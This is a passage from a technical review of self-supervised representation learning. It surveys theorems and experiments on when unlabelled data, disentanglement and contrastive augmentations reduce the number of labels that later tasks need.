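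Their error bound for pooling is never worse than the one for splitting, and for some augmentations it is much better. For solarisation, which shifts each pixel's brightness by an amount that depends on its current value, the leading term is smaller by a factor of √*L*. With *L* = 16 augmentations that is a factor of 4, the same improvement splitting would get from 16 times as many images. The proofs for particular augmentations use idealised data, such as images spread evenly over a cube or sphere, and the comparison is again between upper bounds. In simulations with MNIST digits, pooling recovered the stable directions more accurately than splitting.

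These results concern the number of unlabelled images needed, not the number of labels. They affect the later task because errors in the estimated directions add to the probe's error, however many labels it has. Fleissner and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, assume that the label does not depend on the directions that augmentation changes, so the advice to add more augmentations applies only while this holds. Masking a few background pixels removes irrelevant variation, but with enough different masks every pixel is treated as irrelevant, including those that show the digit.

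## Proofs of what unlabelled data cannot provide

The theorems showing that pretraining helps all assume some link between the unlabelled inputs and the later labels. Several negative results show that this assumption is necessary.

### Complete information can save no labels

An encoder that copies or encrypts its input loses no information, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of RSA encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, but a predictor with realistic computing power can extract almost no information from it.

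The number of labels needed is easy to calculate in an invented example. Each input is a string of 20 random bits, and the label is the first bit. After ten labelled examples, usually only one of the 20 positions still matches every label, so the learner has found the rule. If every string is then replaced with another according to a secret random table that never uses the same replacement twice, the new strings still determine the labels, but knowing one string's label gives practically no information about another's. A thousand labelled examples cover about 0.1% of the 1,048,576 possible strings, and the learner has to guess the rest, so its accuracy is about 50.05%. To reach 90%, it would need labels for about 839,000 different strings.

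Xu and colleagues propose measuring usable information instead. Choose a family *V* of predictors that the user can actually run, such as linear ones. The usable information in *X* about *Y* is then

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

where H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in *V* can reach without seeing *X*, and H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest it can reach when it sees *X*. Processing can raise this quantity, and decryption raises it from nearly zero. But the definition uses the best predictor in the family, however many labels it would take to find, so even high usable information does not guarantee that a few labels are enough.

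Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, showed the same gap between information and usefulness in trained networks. They encoded the top halves of MNIST digits with an invertible network, which cannot lose information whatever its weights. A linear classifier on the raw pixels was about 85% accurate. Training the network to match top halves with bottom halves raised the accuracy, and training it to obstruct linear classifiers lowered the accuracy to well below 85%. The information was the same throughout, so the form of the features must account for the difference.

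### Unlabelled data cannot single out the true factors

One remedy is to represent each factor of variation in its own coordinates, as Bengio and colleagues advised. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone.

Suppose that pictures of a shape differ only in its size *z*₁ and its brightness *z*₂, and that on suitable scales these are independent standard normal variables. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

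*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2  and  *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

Both *u* and *v* have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so *u* and *v* are also independent standard normal variables.

Two programs can make the same pictures with the same frequencies from different underlying factors. One samples size and brightness independently. The other samples *u* and *v* independently, computes size as (*u* + *v*)/√2 and brightness as (*u* − *v*)/√2, and then draws the picture in the same way. An encoder that outputs size and brightness separately is disentangled for the first program, but for the second, each of its coordinates mixes both underlying factors. No one can tell from the pictures, however many there are, which program made them. People find size and brightness the more natural pair, but that preference does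 not come from the pictures.

The theorem is that, for any two or more independent factors *z* whose distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations *f* leave the distribution unchanged while making every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depend on every factor (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). The normal distribution is only the easiest case. If the factors are uniformly distributed, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the resulting vector, and convert back.

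A plain rotation does not hurt a linear probe, because size is still a weighted sum of *u* and *v*. It does hurt a predictor that saves labels by searching for the few features that matter, because if the rotation mixes 100 factors thoroughly, a task that depends on one factor depends on all 100 features. Another transformation, which also hurts linear probes, turns each point (*z*₁, *z*₂) about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The distribution is again unchanged, but no weighted sum of the new coordinates recovers the size.

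Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and that these must match how the data arose. They do not rule out disentanglement in practice. Independent component analysis, a classical example, can recover independent, non-Gaussian factors if the data is a linear mixture of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether existing methods have suitable biases.

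### The direction of cause and effect

The impossibility of disentanglement does not determine whether unlabelled data reduces the number of labels a task needs, because the task may need only some of the factors, in any arrangement. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the answer depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

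Suppose a factory heats parts to various temperatures and wants to predict which will crack. Temperature (*X*) is the cause and cracking (*Y*) is the effect. If the physics of cracking does not depend on how often the factory uses each temperature, then a log of a million temperatures does not help predict the temperature at which parts start to crack. In symbols, P(*X*) contains no information about P(*Y* | *X*), the labelling rule.

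Handwritten digits work the other way round. A person decides to write a 7, and that decision produces the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture of what the ten digits look like:

P(*x*) = Σ_y P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

If the digits look different enough, their images form clusters, and a few labels can identify which digit each cluster represents. P(*X*) and P(*Y* | *X*) both depend on how people write each digit, so one can be informative about the other.

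Schölkopf and colleagues state that they prove no theorems, and they support their argument by reanalysing published experiments. In one set of regression problems, adding unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets where they judged the label to be a cause of some of the inputs (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give with seven datasets). It usually helped little in the nine datasets where they judged the inputs to be the causes (p = 0.65). They sorted the datasets before this analysis, but by their own judgement. Finding no significant effect in nine datasets is also weak evidence that none exists. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern in language tasks.

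The key assumption is that the mechanism and its inputs are unrelated. This assumption would fail in the factory if the engineers had already learned to avoid temperatures that crack parts, because the gap in the log would show which temperatures those are. Unlabelled data can also help when the assumption holds. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, point out that a predictor's average error depends on which inputs are common, even if the labelling rule does not. For example, if a straight line has to approximate a curve, unlabelled inputs show where the fit matters most.

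In much of perception, as with the digits, the label causes the input, which helps representation learning. A word causes the sound of someone saying it, and a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. Schölkopf and colleagues call such problems "ubiquitous" in machine learning. This causal direction also makes some of the assumptions behind the positive theorems more believable. For example, Lee and colleagues assumed that two parts of an input are independent given the label. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that one would normally expect this if the label is the only cause of both.

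However, many tasks involve predicting a label from both its causes and its effects. For example, a doctor may predict an illness from smoking, which helps to cause it, and from a cough, which results from it. For such tasks, *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) shows that the useful information in unlabelled data lies in the distribution of the effects given the causes, which in this example is how often smokers and non-smokers cough.

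### Limits in the worst case

Even when the label causes the input, a reasonable use of unlabelled data can go wrong. A popular rule places the boundary between classes where inputs are rare. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) considers two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, where the combined inputs are most common. In another of the paper's examples, the classes differ in spread, and the best boundary has an error of about 17%, compared with 21% for the low-density boundary. Someone who also assumed, correctly, that the classes were normal could do better than the low-density rule.

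Their main results assume nothing about how inputs relate to labels. They compare an ordinary supervised learner with one that knows the distribution of inputs exactly, as if it had unlimited unlabelled data. The task is to find a threshold *t* on a line, where every input up to *t* is labelled positive and every input above it is labelled negative. Each learner must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

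The supervised learner can place its threshold at the largest positive example. It fails only if none of its *n* examples falls in the stretch just below *t* that contains a fraction ε of the inputs. This has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so *n* = ln(1/δ)/ε labels are enough. The learner that is also given the input distribution can place its threshold where it halves the probability between the largest positive and the smallest negative example, and it needs at most ln(2/δ)/(2ε) labels. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, these bounds are 300 and 185 labels. As δ shrinks, their ratio approaches 2, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no use of the input distribution can do essentially better than this in the worst case.

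The proof stretches and squeezes the line until the inputs are evenly spread. This keeps every threshold a threshold, so all smooth distributions of inputs are equally hard. Clusters in the data don't help, because the true threshold might fall in the middle of one.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for any family of labelling rules, unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case. According to a survey by Mey and Loog, this is essentially true for families of finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way) when some rule in the family fits the labels perfectly. But the constant can be as large as the VC dimension, so for a large neural network it puts no practical limit on the saving.

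*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) proved that the conjecture is false for infinite VC dimension. Mey and Loog give a more intuitive example, adapted from work by Niyogi. The inputs lie on a closed curve in the plane, with one stretch labelled positive and the rest negative. The curve could have almost any shape, so no supervised learner can guarantee success with a fixed number of labels. A learner that knows the curve from unlabelled data can represent each input by its position along the curve, and then needs labels only to find the two points where the label changes.

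A learner still has to know when it can rely on such an advantage, so *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) considers only error guarantees that the learner can verify from unlabelled data before it obtains any labels. *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) proves that a learner with *m* labels and roughly *m*² unlabelled examples can match the best such guarantee for *m* labels, up to a constant factor in the error. However, a general-purpose method that can only request the rule that best fits a given set of labelled examples needs either close to *m*² labels or an impractically large number of requests. Unlabelled data may therefore contain enough information to reduce the number of labels needed, even if there is no computationally efficient general way to use it.

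### Guarantees that ignore the architecture

Contrastive learning adds an assumption through its augmentations, but *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption may not be enough. The guarantee of HaoChen and colleagues relies on chains of shared augmentations linking photographs of the same class. If no two photographs share an augmentation, no photographs are linked and the guarantee is vacuous.

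Any other guarantee based only on the augmentations and the value of the loss is then vacuous too. We can shuffle the outputs of an encoder that separates cats from dogs, so that each photograph receives the features of another chosen at random. Augmentations of one photograph are still close together and those of different photographs still far apart, so the loss is as low as before. But the cats and dogs are now mixed at random, and if the features have few dimensions compared with the number of photographs, a linear probe does little better than guessing.

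Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with inputs made of many coordinates, each +1 or −1. Only the first few affect the label, and augmentation shrinks all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This seems ideal, because it changes only what is irrelevant. But the signs survive the shrinking, so a flexible encoder can still identify each input exactly. They compared several encoders:

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear probe (%) |
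|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be ideal | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50 |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| The same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder has the worst loss but nearly the best accuracy. It cannot extract signs, so it can reduce the loss only by using the coordinates that augmentation leaves unchanged. Saunshi and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear encoders that covers this example.

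To test whether real augmentations overlap, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class an augmented image came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. This suggests that overlap is rare, although HaoChen and colleagues' theory concerns all possible photographs, which would include many more near-duplicates than a set of 5,000.

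The architecture also mattered on real images. The researchers gave each image a few barely visible pixels that identified it uniquely and survived augmentation. Two architectures, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, reached a very low contrastive loss by using these pixels, and their features were almost useless for classification. A ResNet, a convolutional network, had a higher loss but did not rely on the pixels, and it classified about as well as before. With the ordinary SimCLR augmentations and no added pixels, all three performed similarly, so the choice of architecture matters most when the augmentations are weak or leave a shortcut such as these pixels.

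*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) responded with a theory that includes the encoder's architecture. It shows that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that its architecture can easily represent and ignores others. More data does not replace the bias that the architecture provides. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in experiments where the related pairs varied in too few ways, contrastive training failed to recover the structure of the underlying factors however much data it had, unless the encoder's design restricted the possible solutions.

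These results rule out guarantees based on unlabelled data alone, because the same data always fits some other set of factors or labels for which the features would be poor. They don't show how often such factors or labels arise among natural images and the tasks people care about. The ResNet's success there shows that a suitable bias can be enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) still lists guarantees for predictors built on self-supervised features as an open question.

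## Experiments on synthetic images whose factors are known

Nobody can check whether an encoder has captured all the factors of variation in a photograph, because nobody can list them, so researchers use images drawn by a program. Because the program sets every factor, researchers know the true values and can generate as many labelled examples as an experiment needs. They can then measure both what a representation contains and how many labels a predictor needs to use it.

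Each image in dSprites, the best-known set of this kind, shows a white shape on a black background. The images vary in five factors: the kind of shape, its size, its rotation, and its horizontal and vertical position. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a simple room, with 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles, which makes 480,000 possible images.

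No method can guarantee disentangled features from unlabelled data alone, but existing methods might still produce them on synthetic images whose factors are known. If they do, researchers can test whether those features reduce the number of labels needed.

### Scores for disentanglement

A disentanglement score compares every coordinate of a representation with every known factor and summarizes the result in one number. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the average of a gap computed for each factor. This gap is the information that the best coordinate carries about the factor, minus the information that the second-best carries, divided by the factor's total information. Suppose size has eight equally common values, which amounts to 3 bits. If the best coordinate carries 2.4 bits about size and the second-best carries 0.6, the gap for size is (2.4 − 0.6)/3 = 0.6.

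DCI Disentanglement starts from the coordinates. A predictor learns each factor from the features, and the score records how important each coordinate was for each factor. If the importances of one coordinate, scaled to add up to 1, are *p*₁, …, *p*_K for the *K* factors, that coordinate scores

1 + Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log_K *p*ⱼ

which is 1 if it serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. With two factors and importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.53.

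*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two scores penalise different faults. An encoder that spreads rotation over two coordinates, for example as a sine and a cosine, loses on MIG but can have a perfect DCI score. Putting size and colour into the same coordinate lowers the DCI score but not necessarily MIG. A third measure, the FactorVAE score, tests whether a classifier can tell from the features which factor the program held fixed while varying the rest.

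### A large study that found no reliable saving

The same paper extends the 2019 study that contained the impossibility theorem, from more than 12,000 encoders on seven data sets to more than 14,000 on eight. All the encoders were VAEs with ten coordinates. They differed in the method used to modify the VAE's penalty (six methods), the strength of the modification (six settings per method) and the random seed (50 per setting).

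Locatello and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained predictors to recover the factors from its features, using 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples. One kind of predictor was logistic regression, a linear classifier. The other was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. To measure label savings, they defined

statistical efficiency = accuracy with 100 examples / accuracy with 10,000 examples

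If disentangled features are easier to learn from, a predictor should reach most of its final accuracy with the first 100 examples, and this efficiency should rise with the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable trend of this kind across the data sets. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where encoders with higher DCI and MIG scores were more efficient, but only with the trees.

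The ratio is a poor measure of label savings, however. Suppose one encoder gives 60% accuracy with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000, while another gives 30% and 32%. The second has an efficiency of 0.94 and the first 0.67, although the first is far more accurate at both sizes. In the study, some encoders were highly efficient on a version of dSprites with backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream* because their features were so poor that extra labels hardly helped.

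Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D. This correlation is hard to interpret, because an encoder that captures more information about the factors may lead to higher accuracy for that reason alone.

Few of the encoders were well disentangled, so the study could hardly test the effects of good disentanglement. In the first version, Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. The negative result therefore applies to the methods available in 2019, and Locatello and colleagues warn that better-disentangled encoders might give a different result.

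### Puzzles that involve several factors

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) uses a harder task than recovering one factor at a time. The task is modelled on Raven's matrices, which are puzzles used in intelligence tests. Eight pictures fill all but the bottom-right corner of a three-by-three grid, and the solver chooses the ninth from six candidates. In each row, one, two or three factors stay constant. For example, the three pictures in each row might share a wall colour and a shape, though the colour and shape can differ between rows. The solver must work out from the two complete rows which factors stay constant, then apply the same rule to the third.

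They trained 360 encoders on images from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, with a range of methods, settings and seeds. They then trained ten reasoning networks on the features of each encoder, 3,600 in all. A reasoning network gives each candidate answer the score

*f*( Σ *g*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of the eight given pictures and the candidate, *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are the features of the two pictures, and *f* and *g* are small networks. The highest-scoring candidate is the answer.

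Each training step used 32 newly generated puzzles. The number of labelled examples is therefore 32 times the number of steps, and the network had practically no chance to memorise individual puzzles.

During the first 20,000 steps, reasoning networks on both data sets were clearly more accurate when their encoders had higher FactorVAE scores. DCI predicted accuracy slightly less well, and MIG much less well. The encoder's reconstruction error, which indicates how much information the features have lost, was also a weaker predictor than the FactorVAE score. By 100,000 steps, accuracy no longer correlated strongly with disentanglement, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. A network with enough examples can learn to use mixed-up features, but it can't recover missing information.

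Average accuracy reached about 80% on the dSprites puzzles and 90% on the Shapes3D puzzles, where guessing would give 17%. These averages show how difficult the puzzles were. To measure the benefit of disentanglement, van Steenkiste and colleagues report rank correlations and plot the difference in accuracy between the more and less disentangled halves of the encoders, but they do not convert this into a number of labels saved.

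"Few samples" also has an unusual meaning here, because 20,000 steps use 640,000 labelled puzzles. The experiment shows that disentangled features speed up learning from a stream of new examples. It was designed to avoid overfitting, which would be a major concern for someone who had only 100 labelled puzzles and had to reuse them.

Still, the result is good evidence that the form of the features matters. Most of the encoders could reconstruct their images well, so missing information is unlikely to explain the early differences. Networks that received the true factors also learned within a few thousand steps, while many of those trained from scratch on the images did poorly, and some never did better than chance. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement* repeated the test with another kind of encoder.

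In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), the encoders learned from pairs of images that shared some factors. On Shapes3D, the encoders with the best training loss again led to better reasoning networks, and again only at low sample sizes.

### Why the predictor matters

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) helps reconcile the two results by showing that separating the factors greatly helps some predictors but doesn't help others at all.

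Suppose one encoder outputs the true factors *z* and another outputs *Lz*, where *L* is an invertible matrix. If the weights *w* fit the labels best on the first encoder's features, the weights *wL*⁻¹ make the same predictions on the second's, because *wL*⁻¹*Lz* = *wz*. A linear predictor without a penalty on its weights therefore does equally well with either encoder, however few labels it has, as long as the labels determine a unique best fit.

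The weights themselves can be very different. After the 45-degree rotation that mixed size and brightness into *u* and *v*, a predictor of size needs two non-zero weights, (0.71, 0.71), instead of one, (1, 0). Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the rotation does not affect it. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which rises from 1 to 1.41. It favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero, and mixing the factors removes that sparsity.

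A case with *k* = 100 features and a task that depends on *s* = 3 factors shows how much is at stake. Ordinary least squares has an excess error of about σ²*k*/*n*, or 100σ²/*n*. If each factor has its own feature and the features are not too strongly correlated, the standard theory of sparse regression gives an error of the order of

σ² *s* log *k* / *n*

Here *s* log *k* is 3 × 4.6 = 13.8. The log *k* factor is there because the right features have to be found. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 features from 100, but the number of labels needed to rule out the wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of that number. The table gives the number of labels needed for an excess error of 0.1σ², with the unknown constant in the sparse formula set to 1.

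| Predictor | Features | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all 100 features | separate or mixed | 1,000 |
| Sparse predictor that must find the 3 relevant features | separate | about 140 |
| Least squares on the 3 relevant features, known in advance | separate | 30 |

A predictor restricted to three features fails when the features are mixed. If the mixing spreads the relevant information evenly over 100 uncorrelated features, any three capture only 3% of it, and more labels do not help. The advantage of separate features also shrinks as a task uses more factors. By this rough formula, the advantage disappears at 22 relevant factors, where *s* log *k* exceeds 100.

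Lachapelle and colleagues simulated a similar case in which only 5 of 100 features affected the labels. With 25 labelled examples, the lasso on separate features explained more than half of the variation in the labels, while the lasso on mixed features and ridge regression on either kind explained almost none. The lasso needed 50 examples to reach its best performance on separate features and 150 on mixed ones. When 80 of the 100 features affected the labels, separating the features helped much less.

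This account fits the exception in the large study, where disentanglement helped on Shapes3D when the predictor was a decision tree. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it can pick out a few useful coordinates much as a sparse predictor does. The puzzles are also sparse, since only one to three factors stay constant in each. But the theory covers linear predictors, and Lachapelle and colleagues did not rerun either experiment, so this plausible explanation still needs a direct test.

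### What it costs to separate the factors

A sparse predictor can save labels only if the encoder separates the factors, and finding such an encoder also takes labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models to see how many labels this takes. On four sets of synthetic images, 100 images labelled with their factors were enough to pick out well-disentangled encoders by their MIG or DCI scores, even when the labels were coarse or 10% of them were random. Using the labels during training worked better still.

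These labels count towards the total needed, and each one covers many factors. Fully labelling 100 images of a scene with 100 factors would take 10,000 separate judgements, far more than the roughly 860 labels saved in the worked case. Labelling only some of the factors takes less work and still helped in the study, but the effort makes most sense when many later tasks share the encoder.

Labels from other tasks can also separate the factors. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if an encoder serves many tasks that each depend on only some factors, forcing every task's predictor to be as sparse as possible yields disentangled features. The tasks must be varied enough. For example, for every factor, the tasks that ignore it must together use all the others. On Shapes3D, with 50 labelled examples per task and a continuous supply of new tasks, the method recovered the factors even when they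 were strongly correlated.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, obtain a related result without a sparsity penalty. They prove that a system must encode the underlying factors if it gives optimal answers to enough different classification tasks about noisy inputs. Their looser definition of disentanglement requires each factor to have its own direction, roughly at right angles to the others, but the direction need not line up with a coordinate axis. The mixed features in Lachapelle and colleagues' simulation meet that definition, but the lasso gained little from them at small sample sizes.

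Litany, Morcos and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations*, trained an encoder on simulated house numbers so that a linear transformation of its features could reset any one factor, such as the font or the background colour, to a standard value. After further training on real photographs, the encoder matched the best baseline's accuracy with a fifth as many labelled photographs. The simulator had supplied labels for both the digits and the factors, so the saving came from knowing the factors in advance and is little evidence of what unlabelled data can do.

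### Pretraining compared with training from scratch

The studies of disentanglement mostly compare pretrained encoders with one another, but Newell and Deng compared pretraining with training from scratch to find out what it saves. They rendered objects of ten kinds, such as chairs and aeroplanes, and could make the images harder by varying texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. They pretrained networks as VAEs, by predicting how far an image had been turned, and with two contrastive methods, CMC and AMDIM. They then fine-tuned the networks to recognise objects, estimate their orientation, outline them or estimate depth.

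Pretraining saved the most labels when labels were scarce. Because the baseline usually caught up before its performance levelled off, Newell and Deng infer that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting. They argue that if it helped the network fit the training data better, some benefit should remain when labels are plentiful.

Pretraining also saved more labels for a larger network, ResNet50, than for a small one, partly because ResNet50 did worse when trained from scratch on few labels. A large saving can therefore reflect a weak baseline as well as good features.

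The best method depended on the task: CMC for recognising objects and estimating their orientation, predicting rotations for outlining objects, and AMDIM for estimating depth. On the hardest images, a linear probe recognised 74.5% of objects from AMDIM's features and 32.9% from those of the rotation method, yet the rotation method saved more labels after fine-tuning.

These conditions favour pretraining because the unlabelled images came from exactly the same source as the labelled ones, a closer match than most users will have.

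### Larger encoders and real images

Disentanglement can save few labels on toy images. The encoders in the large study had only ten coordinates, so by the least-squares formula, a linear predictor that uses all ten needs only about 100 labels for an excess error of 0.1σ². Larger encoders have hundreds or thousands of features, so a sparse predictor could in principle save far more labels.

This is harder to test on photographs, because nobody knows their true factors. Lachapelle and colleagues tried sparse predictors, which use only some of the features, on *mini*ImageNet, a set of photographs for learning from few labels. They had about 16,000 features and at most 25 labelled examples per task. Moderately sparse predictors were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and very sparse ones were less accurate.

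*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) compared the full features of a large pretrained encoder, a vision transformer trained with the self-distillation method DINO, with a disentangled version that had only ten features. On one set of images, many of which showed several cells, the disentangled features gave lower accuracy and needed fine-tuning to catch up. The paper suggests that these images may have more factors than ten features could represent. The lower accuracy may therefore come from compressing the features rather than from separating the factors, and a fairer test would keep the number of features the same.

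Tasks on synthetic images are also unusually convenient, because the program samples the factors independently and the experimenter builds the labels from those same factors. In photographs, factors tend to occur together, as cows and grass do, and a label such as a diagnosis may depend on a factor that nobody listed. Even if an encoder separates every factor in Shapes3D, that result doesn't show whether it would find the unlisted one.

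## Which factors of variation each training method keeps or discards

The usual argument that learned features reduce the need for labels assumes that they capture most of the ways inputs differ. No common training method aims for this directly. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match two versions of an image, and masked prediction trains it to fill in what is hidden. The encoder keeps the factors that help with its training task and may discard the rest.

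### What augmentations remove

If a photograph shows a red cup near the left edge, SimCLR might crop one copy to centre the cup and recolour another to turn the cup blue. A feature that recorded the cup's hue or position would differ between the two copies and raise the loss, so training tends to remove it. The cup's shape is the same in both copies and unlike the shapes in most other images, so a feature that records shape helps to match the pair.

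Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They divide the factors behind an image into content *c*, which augmentation never changes, and style *s*, which it may change. The original image is *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*) and the augmented one is *x*′ = *f*(*c*, *s*′). The encoder *g* has one output between 0 and 1 for each content factor, and training minimises

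average of ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² − H(*g*(*x*))

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the features spread evenly over their range. With many unrelated images per batch, the SimCLR loss approximates this one.

An encoder that uses only content can achieve the best value of both terms at once. Its features are identical for *x* and *x*′, which makes the first term zero, and a suitable rescaling spreads them evenly, which maximises the entropy. Any other encoder that minimises the loss must therefore reach the same two values. Its features cannot depend on style, because some change that augmentation can produce would then alter them and raise the first term above zero. They must also keep all the content, because dropping any of it would leave part of the range unused and lower the entropy.

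The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and an encoder with exactly as many outputs as content factors. In simulations, encoders with extra outputs also stored some style. The theorem also allows the encoder to output any invertible function of the content, so it shows which information survives but not how many labels a probe needs to use it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary augmentations on rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots, cows and hares, with known positions, rotations and hues. They trained SimCLR encoders with different augmentations and probed the eight outputs. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing would score 0.14. The other columns give *R*², the share of a factor's variation that the probe explains.

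| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed most of the information about hue, and cropping removed position and rotation. Only combining the two, as SimCLR usually does, preserved class information well.

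In the doctoral dissertation that includes this study, *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, Sharma (2024) concludes that object class survives while position, hue and rotation tend to be lost. The last row supports this for hue but much less for position and rotation. Part of each score comes from object class, because the researchers made classes such as cows tend towards certain hues and rotations. When they changed the object's hue directly between paired images, the probe still scored 0.30, so the 0.30 in the last row probably reflects only the class. The same test for rotation gave 0.28, well below the 0.56 in the table.

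Users also tend to lose less information than the table suggests, because they normally take features from the layer before the projector. At that layer, with small crops and colour distortion, the probe explained about 90% of the variation in object position, 80% in rotation and 58% in background hue. It explained almost none of the variation in spotlight hue at either layer.

Sharma points out that a self-driving car must locate objects as well as name them, and suggests training on pairs of images that differ slightly in every factor. Position then still helps the encoder match an image to its partner, because positions differ much more between unrelated images. On synthetic images, contrastive encoders trained on such pairs kept every factor and separated the factors from one another. Consecutive video frames could supply similar pairs. In two video collections, objects usually moved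 and changed size only slightly between frames, with occasional large jumps. Sharma acknowledges that challenges remain for real-world data.

### When one easy feature is enough

When an encoder was trained only with small crops, the probe recovered the background hue perfectly but did no better than guessing at the class. By the theorem, the encoder should have preserved the class, because cropping an image does not change which animal it shows. Background hue was apparently enough to match the pairs, so learning shapes would have done little more to reduce the training loss.

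*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes feature suppression, in which a model uses only some of the features that could solve the training task, often the simpler ones. This can also happen in supervised training. The paper shows that minimising the contrastive loss does not generally prevent it, although choosing different pairs can change which features the model uses.

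Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured the effect by tagging each image with a random number. They wrote the number in binary and added one channel per bit, with the same value at every pixel. Augmentation changed only the red, green and blue channels, so both versions of an image carried the same tag.

A short tag added to each image is enough for a contrastive encoder to match pairs, because the encoder only has to tell an image apart from the others in its batch. With 15 bits there are 32,768 possible tags. In a batch of 1,024 images, the chance that another image shares a given tag is about 3%, so an encoder that uses only the tag can match almost every pair. On CIFAR-10, adding fewer than 15 bits made the features as poor as expected from an encoder that ignored the photograph completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did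 not prevent this. Larger batches are a poor remedy because each extra bit doubles the batch size required, and 30 bits would take more than a billion images. Tags did much less damage to the features of a VAE trained on MNIST digits, presumably because a tag does not help to rebuild the digit.

Chen and colleagues also placed two MNIST digits on one canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. They trained SimCLR with crops and then tested a linear probe on single digits. When both training digits were 20 pixels wide, accuracy on digits of that size was 98.7%. It fell to 87.5% when the larger digit was 50 pixels wide, 24.9% at 60 and 20.3% at 80, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit was 99.4%. A network trained with labels still recognised the small digit 99.0% of the time, so the images contained the information and the architecture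 could use it. A smaller τ in the contrastive loss helped, but accuracy still fell to 39.9%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these images are artificial, but similar shortcuts can arise in real images. *CytoNet* (2025) examines a SimCLR encoder trained on microscope images of the human cerebral cortex. For four sample images, the nearest neighbours shared blood-vessel patterns or tissue shape, but often came from a different cortical area. Four samples are only an illustration, but this failure is expected when vessels make pairs easy to match.

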